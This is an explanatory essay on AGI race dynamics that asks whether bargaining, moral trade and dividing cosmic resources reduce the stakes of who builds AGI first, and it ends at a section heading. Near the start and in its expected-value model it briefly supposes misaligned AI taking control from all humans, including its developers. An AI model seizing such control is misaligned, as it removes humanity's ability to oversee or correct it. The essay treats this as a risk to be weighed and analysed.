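# Moral trade and power-sharing: does it matter who reaches AGI first?

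## The case for racing to AGI and the case that bargaining weakens it

The race to AGI is the competition among companies and states, above all the United States and China, to be first to build artificial general intelligence. People who urge their own side to hurry usually assume that the winner will decide the long-term future, and that most of the future's potential value would be lost if a rival won. A smaller group of writers replies that human parties with different values could divide the future's resources and trade over them, so that each would get most of what it wants no matter who built AGI first. If they are right, keeping AI under human control matters more than which humans build it first. These trades could include moral trade, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

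Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could also do AI research. They call the resulting burst of progress an intelligence explosion.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined developers who train an AI to make humans smile but get one that covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. The cases that matter here are mostly those where such an AI takes control from all humans, including its developers.

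A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation descended from ours could reach. Nearly everything that people might ever have to divide is beyond Earth. The Sun holds about 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the galaxy contains at least a hundred billion other stars.

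### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, set out the best-known version of the case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare's summary, the essay claims that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, and that whether the United States or China reached superintelligence first would decide which country dominated the world. His reasoning is in the chapter *the free world must prevail*.

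Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and he finds it plausible that a few months would be enough. Even a nuclear arsenal might not protect the side that is behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and launchers.

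The second step is that a dictatorship could become permanent. No past dictatorship lasted forever, but a robotic army and police force that obeyed a single leader would leave nobody to stage a coup or join a revolt. If America and its allies lose, Aschenbrenner concludes, "we risk it all". He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants to keep the institutions that let a society notice and correct its errors. His argument does not rest on a belief that American values are better.

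In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner dismisses an arms-control treaty as fanciful, since either side could break out in secret and pull permanently ahead. He wants a lead large enough to allow a pause for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems, which would be impossible with a lead of only two months. He also supports bargaining with China, provided that the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would then offer noninterference in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. He allows that a victorious Chinese government might likewise leave others alone, but he won't count on it, citing the camps in Xinjiang and the suppression of Hong Kong.

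*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, found his predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, and the race argument depends on both.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares much of this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He adds that AI may make autocratic repression permanent. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Any country that met the coalition's standards could join, members would keep authority over their own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The proposal is therefore also an offer to rivals, but one condition is that members reject AI-powered repression, which the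 present Chinese government would probably regard as a demand to change its system.

By September 2026, Amodei had also called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI hands it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

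In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) says that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and rejects the view that it is fixed. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar slowdown on every competitor. Puel still counts the race against China among the reasons for the plan, since Amodei now wants to go slower without letting China catch up.

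Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, before a better model leads to military domination, and argues that manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should matter too. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

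It is also unclear what harm a rival's victory would do. The rival might conquer everyone else. It might merely become rich and admired, so that other countries copied its institutions. Or it might make its own regime impossible to remove and leave the rest of the world alone. Most Americans would value these outcomes very differently, but the slogans don't distinguish between them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, buying a full page of *The Washington Post* to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

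### The reply and its early forms

The reply is that a rival who wins a decisive strategic advantage would command far more resources than any government has ever had. A thousandth of those resources might give the losers nearly everything they wanted, if a limited amount can satisfy them. Where the two sides want different things, they can do better than a proportional split, because each can trade what it values little for what it values highly. A misaligned AI that has already taken control may have no reason to bargain, so people who make this reply consider losing to AI much worse than losing to other humans.

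The argument that bargaining weakens the case for racing depends mainly on two conditions. The winner has to keep its promise when nobody can force it to, and the losers have to want something that a division of resources can give them. Someone who wants no dictatorship to exist anywhere will not be satisfied with a share of the galaxies.

Part of this argument goes back to 2004, when Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, proposed that the first superintelligence should carry out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. He meant what people would want, where their wishes agree, if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. One of his stated reasons was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure from which the AI starts. If a project bases that procedure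 on everyone's wishes, outsiders have less reason to sabotage the project or try to beat it to superintelligence.

When asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, Yudkowsky first answered that they would fail at the engineering and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He added that well-meaning university researchers would fail just as completely and were far more likely to do so first. His second answer supposes terrorists who are careful enough to succeed and afraid of their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American who was writing a superintelligence. He would never follow advice to implement the Qur'an. He might agree to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation, but the terrorists would then have to do the same. Yudkowsky thinks they could accept that, since they expect everyone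 to embrace Islam on reflection.

This is a kind of agreement, but it differs from trade because nobody receives a share. Each side accepts the procedure because it expects its own view to prevail, and where their views conflict, at least one side must be wrong. The peace depends on neither side knowing the result. Yudkowsky first excludes the projects of people who simply want to own the world (his stock example is a man called Dennis), and then those of people without the caution to fear that they are mistaken. A race between governments may include many projects of the first kind. He wrote that he did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and that as long as they did not know either, they could agree not to care.

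He thought the quarrel was premature in any case. He argued that the intentions of an AI's designer make no difference to the outcome until somebody solves the technical problem of alignment. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the scheme for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended Yudkowsky's idea from the AI's goals to the distribution of its proceeds. He defends a "common good principle", on which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. For companies he suggested a windfall clause, in which a firm promises in advance to distribute to everyone any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Firms have reason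 to make the promise early, because it costs them almost nothing while they have little prospect of earning that much. But the plan depends on the promise still binding a firm after it has won the race. Bostrom also expected collaboration to reduce the haste that tempts rivals to skimp on safety.

### The exchange rate between winning and safety

A short calculation puts both arguments on one scale. Take a single party and let its own victory be worth 1 to it. A future that its human rival wins is worth r, the rival-win value, and a future under misaligned AI is worth m. Let q be the probability that AI turns out misaligned, whoever builds it, and p the probability that this party wins if AI is aligned. The expected value of the future, by this party's lights, is

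EV = (1 − q)[p + (1 − p)r] + qm

The bracketed term is the average value of a future with aligned AI, taken over the cases where the party wins and those where it loses. Formal race models derive p and q from how fast each side chooses to go, but here both are given.

Now suppose the party can hurry, which raises p a little and q a little. Each unit of p gains it (1 − q)(1 − r), the gap between winning and losing, which counts only if AI is aligned. Each unit of q costs it p + (1 − p)r − m, the average loss when a future with aligned AI becomes one with misaligned AI. As long as that loss is positive, the party breaks even when gain and cost match. The extra misalignment risk worth accepting per point of winning probability is therefore

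(1 − q)(1 − r) / [p + (1 − p)r − m]

Suppose the party has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), the chance of misalignment is one in ten (q = 0.1) and misaligned AI has no value (m = 0). If r is 0.1, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the denominator is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the party should accept up to about 1.5 percentage points of extra misalignment risk for each extra point of winning probability. If r is 0.9, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.95, or about 0.09 points. These rates are for small changes. A crash programme that raised p from 50 to 60 per cent would justify a rise in q from 10 to about 22.7 per cent in the first case, and to about 10.9 per cent in the second.

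The party's position in the race also matters, but only when r is low. Throughout the table, q is 0.1 and m is 0.

| Rival-win value r | Far behind (p = 0.1) | Level (p = 0.5) | Far ahead (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A laggard has reason to take large risks if it expects to lose nearly everything, but not at r = 0.9. A high q also discourages gambling, which is the argument Yudkowsky made. At q = 0.9, with an even chance of winning and r still at 0.1, a party would accept at most about 0.16 percentage points of extra risk to raise its chance of winning by one point, because it would be unlikely to survive even if it won.

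All this assumes that hurrying reduces safety. Aschenbrenner partly denies it: a longer lead gives more time for checks, so a policy that lengthens the lead could raise p and lower q together, with no trade-off. Export controls on chips might work that way, unless the rival responds by taking less care over safety. Some safety measures also shorten the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the more AI matters, the more it matters who gets it first, but estimates that the safety laws under discussion in the United States would add only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. That would shrink a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. In the level case, even a party with r = 0.1 should give up about two-thirds of a point of winning probability to remove one point of misalignment risk. At r = 0.9 it should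 give up more than ten. The hard cases are measures that shorten the lead a lot, such as a long pause by one side alone.

Advocates of racing and their critics can agree on all of this arithmetic. They disagree about how bargaining changes r and m, for which several people have published estimates. If a hostile winner rules permanently and shares nothing, r is near zero. Even a simple deal raises r if the winner honours it. Suppose two parties who value resources in strict proportion to their amount agree to split everything equally. Each gets half whoever wins, so a rival's victory is worth as much to it as its own. This means r is 1 on the scale where a party's own victory counts as 1, and neither party gains anything by hurrying.

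Bargains with misaligned AI have the opposite effect. If an AI that had taken control left humans a decent share, m would rise and the party would lose less from misalignment. With r at 0.9, raising m from 0 to 0.8 increases the acceptable risk in the level case from 0.09 points to 0.6. If the party could expect equally good terms from a human rival and a misaligned AI, r and m would be equal and the formula would reduce to (1 − q)/p. The acceptable risk in the example would then be 1.8 points however generous the terms, which is more than at r = 0.1 and m = 0.

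## Arguments from moral trade: how much two parties can both get

How much a party loses when its rival wins depends partly on whether the same resources can serve both sides' aims. Philosophers first studied this question through small cases, such as two friends bargaining over meat and charity. The same reasoning applies to a race for AGI, but the gain from trade depends heavily on how quickly each side stops valuing additional resources as it gets more.

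### Ord's theory of moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) begins with two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. For a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

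People can also trade when they disagree completely about an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity to support it. Because the two gifts would cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can still make sense to both of them if they are overconfident about their own side. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each regards the two political gifts together as worth $500 to their own side. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar spent on their own side's lobbying. Even a donor who thinks the opposing campaign is useless should agree if a dollar to Oxfam does more than half as much good. An AGI race resembles this dispute to the extent that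 the two sides' efforts cancel out.

Ord's definition of moral trade excludes some deals between people who disagree about ethics. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, the deal doesn't qualify, because their different needs explain it. In a pure moral trade, both parties think the result is morally better. Ord calls other moral trades mixed. For example, someone might pay a stranger to stop eating meat, and the stranger might only want the money. The definition also covers people who share a moral theory that gives them different loyalties, such as two mothers who each think they owe most to their own family, or two patriots from rival countries.

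Ord plots two parties' options as points on a graph. The height of a point shows how good the first party thinks the option is, and its distance to the right shows how good the second party thinks it is. One point is the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. Both parties prefer any option above and to the right of it. The best of these are Pareto optimal, meaning no other option is better for one party and at least as good for the other. If there are several, the parties can waste part of the gain arguing over which to choose.

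Sometimes no simple option is better for both people than the default. Ord imagines two people who spend Sunday afternoon on separate good causes. They would achieve more together, but each thinks helping with the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. Suppose working alone is worth 10 to each, while teaming up is worth 16 to the person whose project they choose and 8 to the helper. Neither will volunteer to help, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 12. They could also take turns each week, or the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers.

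If two parties racing to AGI make no deal, one of them will get everything, and neither knows which. Each party will therefore want a deal only if it prefers the deal to that gamble, which depends on its attitude to risk.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, and counterfactual trust that he would not have given up meat anyway. Contracts and deposits can help with the diet, but no court can establish what Paul would otherwise have done. A government that pays a rival to promise noninterference has the same problem, because the rival may never have intended to interfere. Ord also notes that most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts only by their results, imply that it would be wrong to keep a deal when nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage might face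 neither enforcement nor a risk to its reputation.

Moral trade is rare today. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states to swap votes. Some sites closed because their operators feared prosecution, although a federal appeals court later ruled vote swapping legal. Another site, Repledge, planned to cancel opposing political donations before the 2012 election and send the money to charity. It went offline before anyone could trade, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on a request for legal advice. If people don't make these trades when $1,000 is at stake, they may not make them in a race to AGI either, though larger stakes would give them more reason to overcome the legal and practical obstacles.

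### Rivals for control of the future

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applied similar reasoning to AGI two years before Ord's paper. He imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Whoever builds AGI first decides what happens to the ecosystems. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each side's expected value is 50.

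A deal can do better because the ecologists care about some parts of an ecosystem more than others. The welfarists could eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that ecologists would miss least. They could preserve some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this arrangement at about 60, and each would get it for certain.

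He draws the possible deals as a curve that bulges outward from the straight line of possible gambles. On his illustrative curve, a deal worth x to the welfarists is worth 100 − x²/100 to the ecologists, so a deal that both value equally is worth about 62 to each. The curve bulges because of diminishing returns. Each side can secure what it cares about most and then concede what matters less to it. If the two sides wanted exactly opposite things, the curve would flatten into the line and they would gain nothing from a deal.

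Parties who don't mind risk can also gain if they want different kinds of resources. In Tomasik's example, one faction wants to fill the universe with flourishing simulated minds and needs stars for energy, while another wants paperclips and needs planets for iron and carbon. Each can bargain as if it already owned a share of everything equal to its chance of winning. Suppose each has an even chance and places 90 per cent of the total value on the resource it needs most. If owning everything is worth 1, half of everything is worth 0.5 to each. If the first faction takes all the stars and the second takes all the planets, each gets 0.9.

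People with small demands and little chance of winning gain the most from a compromise. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself. She has almost no hope of winning the race, but others could satisfy her with a tiny share of their resources. Her chance of getting what she wants is therefore roughly the chance that a compromise goes through.

### Dividing the galaxies

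In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described an early version of dividing the universe with an AI. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes the passage and criticises it. Bostrom supposes that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, and that an AI therefore converts the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. This would probably kill everyone alive. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and leave the AI the rest, which he puts at a hundred billion galaxies.

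Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, presents the split as a bargain between humans. In its example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and want a familiar kind of utopia. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all other reachable galaxies, each group gets a future very close to the best it can imagine.

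The utilitarians give up very little. According to *A Map of the Universe*, our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, and radio signals from Earth could eventually reach about 2 × 10²¹. The Milky Way therefore holds about one ten-billionth of the stars those signals could reach. Spacecraft are slower and would reach fewer, but even if they reached only a thousandth as many, the Milky Way's share would be about one ten-millionth.

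Haggstrom thinks these fractions are irrelevant, because a decision to spare the Milky Way changes only what happens in the Milky Way. Someone who believes in maximising pleasure must therefore compare, say, 10²⁴ beings who thrive there with 10⁴⁵ who would be even happier, and conclude that sparing the galaxy would be far worse than any other wrong ever committed on Earth. Citing the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom nevertheless admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

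The objection is much weaker against a bargain made before anyone has won. A utilitarian with an even chance of victory who trades away one galaxy gains, on average, almost half of the reachable universe. But once the utilitarian has won, they face exactly the choice Haggstrom describes, and the same preferences that made the deal attractive give them a reason to break it and take the galaxy back.

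Location is only one of the differences that Forethought expects to support trade even in a technologically mature society:

- Type of resource: some groups may want rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
- Timing: some may want resources soon, perhaps to help people alive today, while others don't mind when they get them.
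- Attitude to risk: nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have settled a distant galaxy, so cautious groups could take the safer regions and leave the gambles to others.

The parties could also choose a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores well on two or more moral views at once. Disagreements about facts, which drive much trading today, may matter less when everyone has superintelligent advisers.

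*Stratified Utopia* describes a settlement in which people's everyday values govern the resources near Earth and their more exotic values govern distant ones. It puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5 per cent, because four conditions must hold: resources go to whoever values them most, everyday and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the resources, the two kinds of values still favour different resources, and the division lasts.

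Distance makes a division harder to maintain. Tomasik calculates that delegates from the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across, would need 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre and another 55 million to send back the decisions. A faction that cheated in a remote galaxy might be able to destroy any inspectors sent there. He therefore favours an agreement before the first probes leave. The agreement could give each faction its own territory, or every probe could carry the same compromise. Spreading the factions across all the galaxies would let them watch one another. But nobody knows how to build AI systems whose goals would stay fixed for billions of years.

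### How the result depends on the shape of preferences

Let u(s) be the value to a party of a share s of all resources, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The scale reflects how the party would gamble. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of another Forethought essay, measures value similarly. It counts one future as twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the better future and extinction within a few hundred years is as good as the lesser future for certain.

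A party with linear preferences has u(s) = s, so twice the resources are worth twice as much. A satiable party might get no benefit from anything beyond 1 per cent of the total. Square-root preferences, u(s) = √s, lie between these, since each extra unit is worth less than the one before but is always worth something. A party with quadratic preferences, u(s) = s², values each extra unit more than the last. The table compares a guaranteed split with a coin flip for everything, assuming that neither party cares what the other does with its share.

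| First party | Second party | Shares | Value of the split | Value of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable at 1% | Linear | 1% and 99% | 1 and 0.99 | 0.5 each |
| Square-root | Square-root | 50% each | 0.71 each | 0.5 each |
| Square-root | Linear | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.58 and 0.67 | 0.5 each |
| Linear | Linear | 50% each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 50% each | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |

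The top row is the strongest case for trade, because both parties get almost everything and each nearly doubles what it could expect from the gamble. Even if the satiable party had only a 1 per cent chance of winning, the linear party could give it 1 per cent of the resources and lose nothing on average. When a square-root party trades with a linear one, both do better than the coin flip under any split that gives the square-root party more than a quarter but less than half of the resources.

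Tomasik notes that two risk-neutral parties with mutually exclusive aims gain nothing from a guaranteed split. He also describes someone who believes that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Such a person would rather gamble for all the matter in the universe than accept half. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare, and *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls views of this kind very implausible.

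The table leaves out the danger of the race. Suppose a peaceful division carries a 5 per cent chance of misaligned AI, which both parties value at zero, and a race carries a 15 per cent chance. Two linear parties would expect 0.475 each from an even split and 0.425 each from the race. This gives them a reason to make a deal, even though an even split would be worth no more to them than the race if the risks were equal.

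A much smaller share helps only some losers. If the winner keeps 99 per cent of the resources and gives the loser 1 per cent, the rival-win value r is 1 for a loser who is satiable at that level, 0.1 under square-root preferences and 0.01 under linear preferences. In the earlier example of a level race, the satiable party should accept no extra misalignment risk to improve its chance of winning. The square-root party should accept up to about 1.5 percentage points of extra risk per percentage point of winning probability. The linear party should accept up to about 1.8, which is almost exactly what it would accept if it expected to get nothing if it lost.

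A winner would have to give up much more to change the incentives of a loser whose utility is linear in resources. To raise r to 0.5, the satiable party needs 0.5 per cent of the resources, the square-root party needs 25 per cent, and the linear party needs 50 per cent.

Losers usually do care what the winner does with the rest. Let v be the value to a linear loser of a future in which the winner uses everything as it pleases, on the same scale. If the loser gets a share s, then

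r = s + (1 − s)v

With s at 1 per cent and v at 0.3, r is about 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from the overlap between the two sides' values. If the winner used its resources in ways the loser considered actively bad, v could be −0.1, and r would be about −0.09. How a rival would use its victory therefore matters more to linear parties than whether it would leave them a token share.

Harms are also a problem for people who seem easy to satisfy. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes moral views that subtract bad things from good things before applying an upper limit from views that apply separate limits to each. On the second kind of view, a small quantity of resources may provide all the good a person can want, but more good things cannot make up for bad ones. Giving such a person their own galaxy would not help if the cruelty they object to continued in someone else's. On the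 summary's model, they would not regard the future as mostly great if even one part in 10²² of resources were used for bad things.

### Hybrid goods and close rivals

Linear parties can still do better than a proportional split if they find a hybrid good. In Forethought's example, hedonists care only about bliss, and another group cares mainly about wisdom. Instead of dividing the resources, they might create one society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

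For two parties with linear values, a hybrid can at most double what each gets from an even split. On each party's scale, devoting all resources to its own ideal is worth 1, so an even split gives each 0.5 and a perfect hybrid gives each 1. If a life of bliss and wisdom is 60 per cent as good as the ideal by each side's standards, each gets 0.6, a gain of one fifth over the even split. At 50 per cent, neither has a reason to prefer it to separate territories. More generally, if a hybrid scores a on one party's scale and b on the other's, both can gain from it only if a + b is greater than 1.

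A hybrid also changes what each side can offer. Tomasik describes a contest between a faction that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The paperclip faction is twice as powerful, so a split by power would give it two thirds of the resources. Suppose someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips, and resources spent on these staples produce 30 per cent as many paperclips as they would in a paperclip factory, without reducing the number of staples. Both factions can then gain. The staple faction could take 40 per cent of the resources and fill its staples with paperclips, which would give it 0.4 instead of 0.33. The paperclip faction would get 0.6 from its own share and 0.12 from the staples, for a total of 0.72 instead of 0.67.

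Parties with similar values may find it harder to form hybrids than parties with different values, a possibility Forethought calls the "narcissism of small differences". In its example, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship matters most, but they worship different deities and agree that no act can worship both at once, so they can't form a hybrid. Either of them might do much better with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, perhaps by building temples in protected forests.

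Similarity can still lower the stakes without any trade. If Annie thought that worship of Bob's deity was 70 per cent as good as worship of her own, a future Bob controlled would be worth 0.7 to her even if he gave her nothing. The dangerous case is two rivals who want to use the same resources for similar purposes but regard each other's version as nearly worthless. Status produces a related problem. Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have, which no division can give to both sides. Two governments that each want to be the leading power on Earth would have the same problem, even with many stars to share.

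### Whether preferences would become linear

Many people now seem to have satiable preferences. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all free and wonderfully happy, in a world with little suffering of any kind. At first, its authors think this is much better than a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Anyone who feels the same way about their own prospects could do well with a small share. But on reflection, the authors conclude that their intuition is mistaken, which suggests that other people might revise theirs too.

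Their argument against the intuition depends on what the upper limit applies to. Suppose someone believes that the value of the universe as a whole has a limit. Humanity can add only a little to that value, and a curve is almost straight over a small range, so this person would bargain as if their preferences were linear. With square-root preferences, for example, if the universe already contains a million units of good and humanity can add one, half a unit is worth half as much as a whole unit, to six decimal places. To stay satiable, the person would have to care about the difference that humanity makes, and the authors think that way of valuing futures has serious problems.

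Wealth might push people in the same direction. Forethought expects some people after AGI to be millions or billions of times richer than anyone reading its essay. Once they have met the desires that are quickly satisfied, they will spend further resources on desires that are satisfied more slowly. Those desires may be altruistic, but someone could also want ever more copies of themselves, longer lives or shrines to their own image. The essay's evidence is about altruism among today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent real return, that yields $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This suggests that great wealth doesn't make people much more generous, but it is little evidence of whether they would want another galaxy as much as their first.

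Wealth affects the case for racing less than it first appears to. Consider a person who can get 90 per cent of all possible value with 1 per cent of the resources, while the other 10 per cent rises in proportion to resources. A 1 per cent share gives her 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.90. Once she has that share, she will spend any further resources on her linear aims, and she may bargain hard for more. But she would still lose far more from a misaligned AI that took everything than from a rival who left her the 1 per cent. Wealth changes what she wants next, but not how much she values what she already has. Her r falls only if her values change so that the linear part counts for more. If the weights were reversed, for example, the same share would be worth only about 0.11.

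Forethought thinks that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI might become much more likely to adopt linear views that give the distant future as much weight as the present. Their values might also move further apart, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Today a hedonist and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied can both support better health care. With much greater power to shape minds, the hedonist might build beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences.

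Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If their views are linear and each thinks the other's favourite experience is nearly worthless, then like Annie and Bob, they have almost nothing to trade. Forethought notes that people might also decline to follow the results of such reflection, or prefer to remain selfish. Nobody has observed such reflection, so linear preferences are a serious possibility, but we don't know how common they would be.

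The timing of a bargain matters for the same reason. People who make a deal while they mainly want security and comfort can get most of what they value from small shares. If they wait until they are rich enough to have both, they may be arguing over galaxies, with each wanting as many as possible.

### Whether satisfying the parties makes the outcome good

A trade can please everyone who takes part and still make the world worse. Ord says that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. It may harm others or violate moral views that nobody represented in the negotiations. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists and the welfarists both prefer their deal to a race, but 40 per cent of the suffering wild animals remain, and the animals had no say. People might also start behaving objectionably in the hope that someone will pay them to stop, and outright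 threats could turn bargaining into a loss.

Ord nevertheless expects many trades to please even people who had no part in them, and he thinks harm to outsiders is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. If there is a correct moral view, he thinks people's views probably cluster near it, so improving the world by their standards should usually improve it by the correct standard too. If human morality were too mistaken for this to hold, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse.

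Forethought is less reassured by that cluster, because it thinks small moral errors can lose most of the value of the future. It distinguishes between how much people with the correct view gain by trading and how good the world is afterwards by that view. If the correct view is satiable, a small share of resources may achieve nearly all of what matters, provided that harms don't spoil it. If it is linear, the result depends mainly on how many resources its supporters hold before they trade. A group with 1 per cent of resources might double its success by sharing a perfect hybrid good with a group of the same size, and still achieve only 2 per cent of what was possible.

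Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess at that starting share. If one person in a hundred has altruistic preferences at the time of the bargain, such people might make up about one in ten of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. The other nine in ten would want unlimited resources for something else.

These concerns are especially serious for a bargain between the winners and losers of an AGI race. Two governments might divide the galaxies in a way that satisfies both sets of leaders but ignores most of the moral views on Earth, including aims that millions of people share but none of the negotiators holds strongly. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future through trade, because a smaller group of bargainers is less likely to include anyone who holds the correct view. The terms that the leaders accept may therefore be weak evidence about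 r as measured by the values of a citizen of either country.

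## A model of many owners who share a minor aim

Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) that trade can achieve far more when very many people take part and share an aim, even one that none of them cares much about. They imagine a million people after an intelligence explosion, each deciding what to do with a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner has linear preferences and values a galaxy devoted to their own project 1,000 times as much as one devoted to the shared good. Owners place no value on each other's private projects.

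Without a deal, each owner chooses the private project and gets one unit of value. If all of them fund the shared good, each gives up that unit but gets 1,000 units, from a million galaxies valued at a thousandth of a unit each. By comparison, a hybrid good can only double the value that two linear parties get. For a hybrid to produce even a hundredfold gain, it would have to be nearly ideal by the standards of 100 value systems at once. People who already share an aim don't need to find a hybrid, and they gain more with every person who joins.

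### Moral public goods

Street lights are a public good because people benefit from them whether or not they helped to pay. A moral public good, such as an end to extreme poverty, is something that many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Christiano (2020) explained the idea in *Moral public goods* with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

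A noble still has no reason to give, because they care a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. By the noble's own standards, a donated coin does a hundredth as much good as a coin kept. But a tax of one coin on every noble sends the peasants a thousand coins, which each noble values ten times as much as keeping their own coin. The nobles would therefore vote for a tax even though none of them would donate. Christiano says they would prefer a 90 per cent income tax, shared out equally, to no tax. A commenter on *Moral public goods* calculated that 90 per cent is about the most they would accept. Their preferred rate is about 45 per cent.

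The economist Milton Friedman had described the same problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), writing that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". Forethought notes the irony that Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who thought private donors could feed the hungry as well as a government could.

### How the spending depends on who holds power

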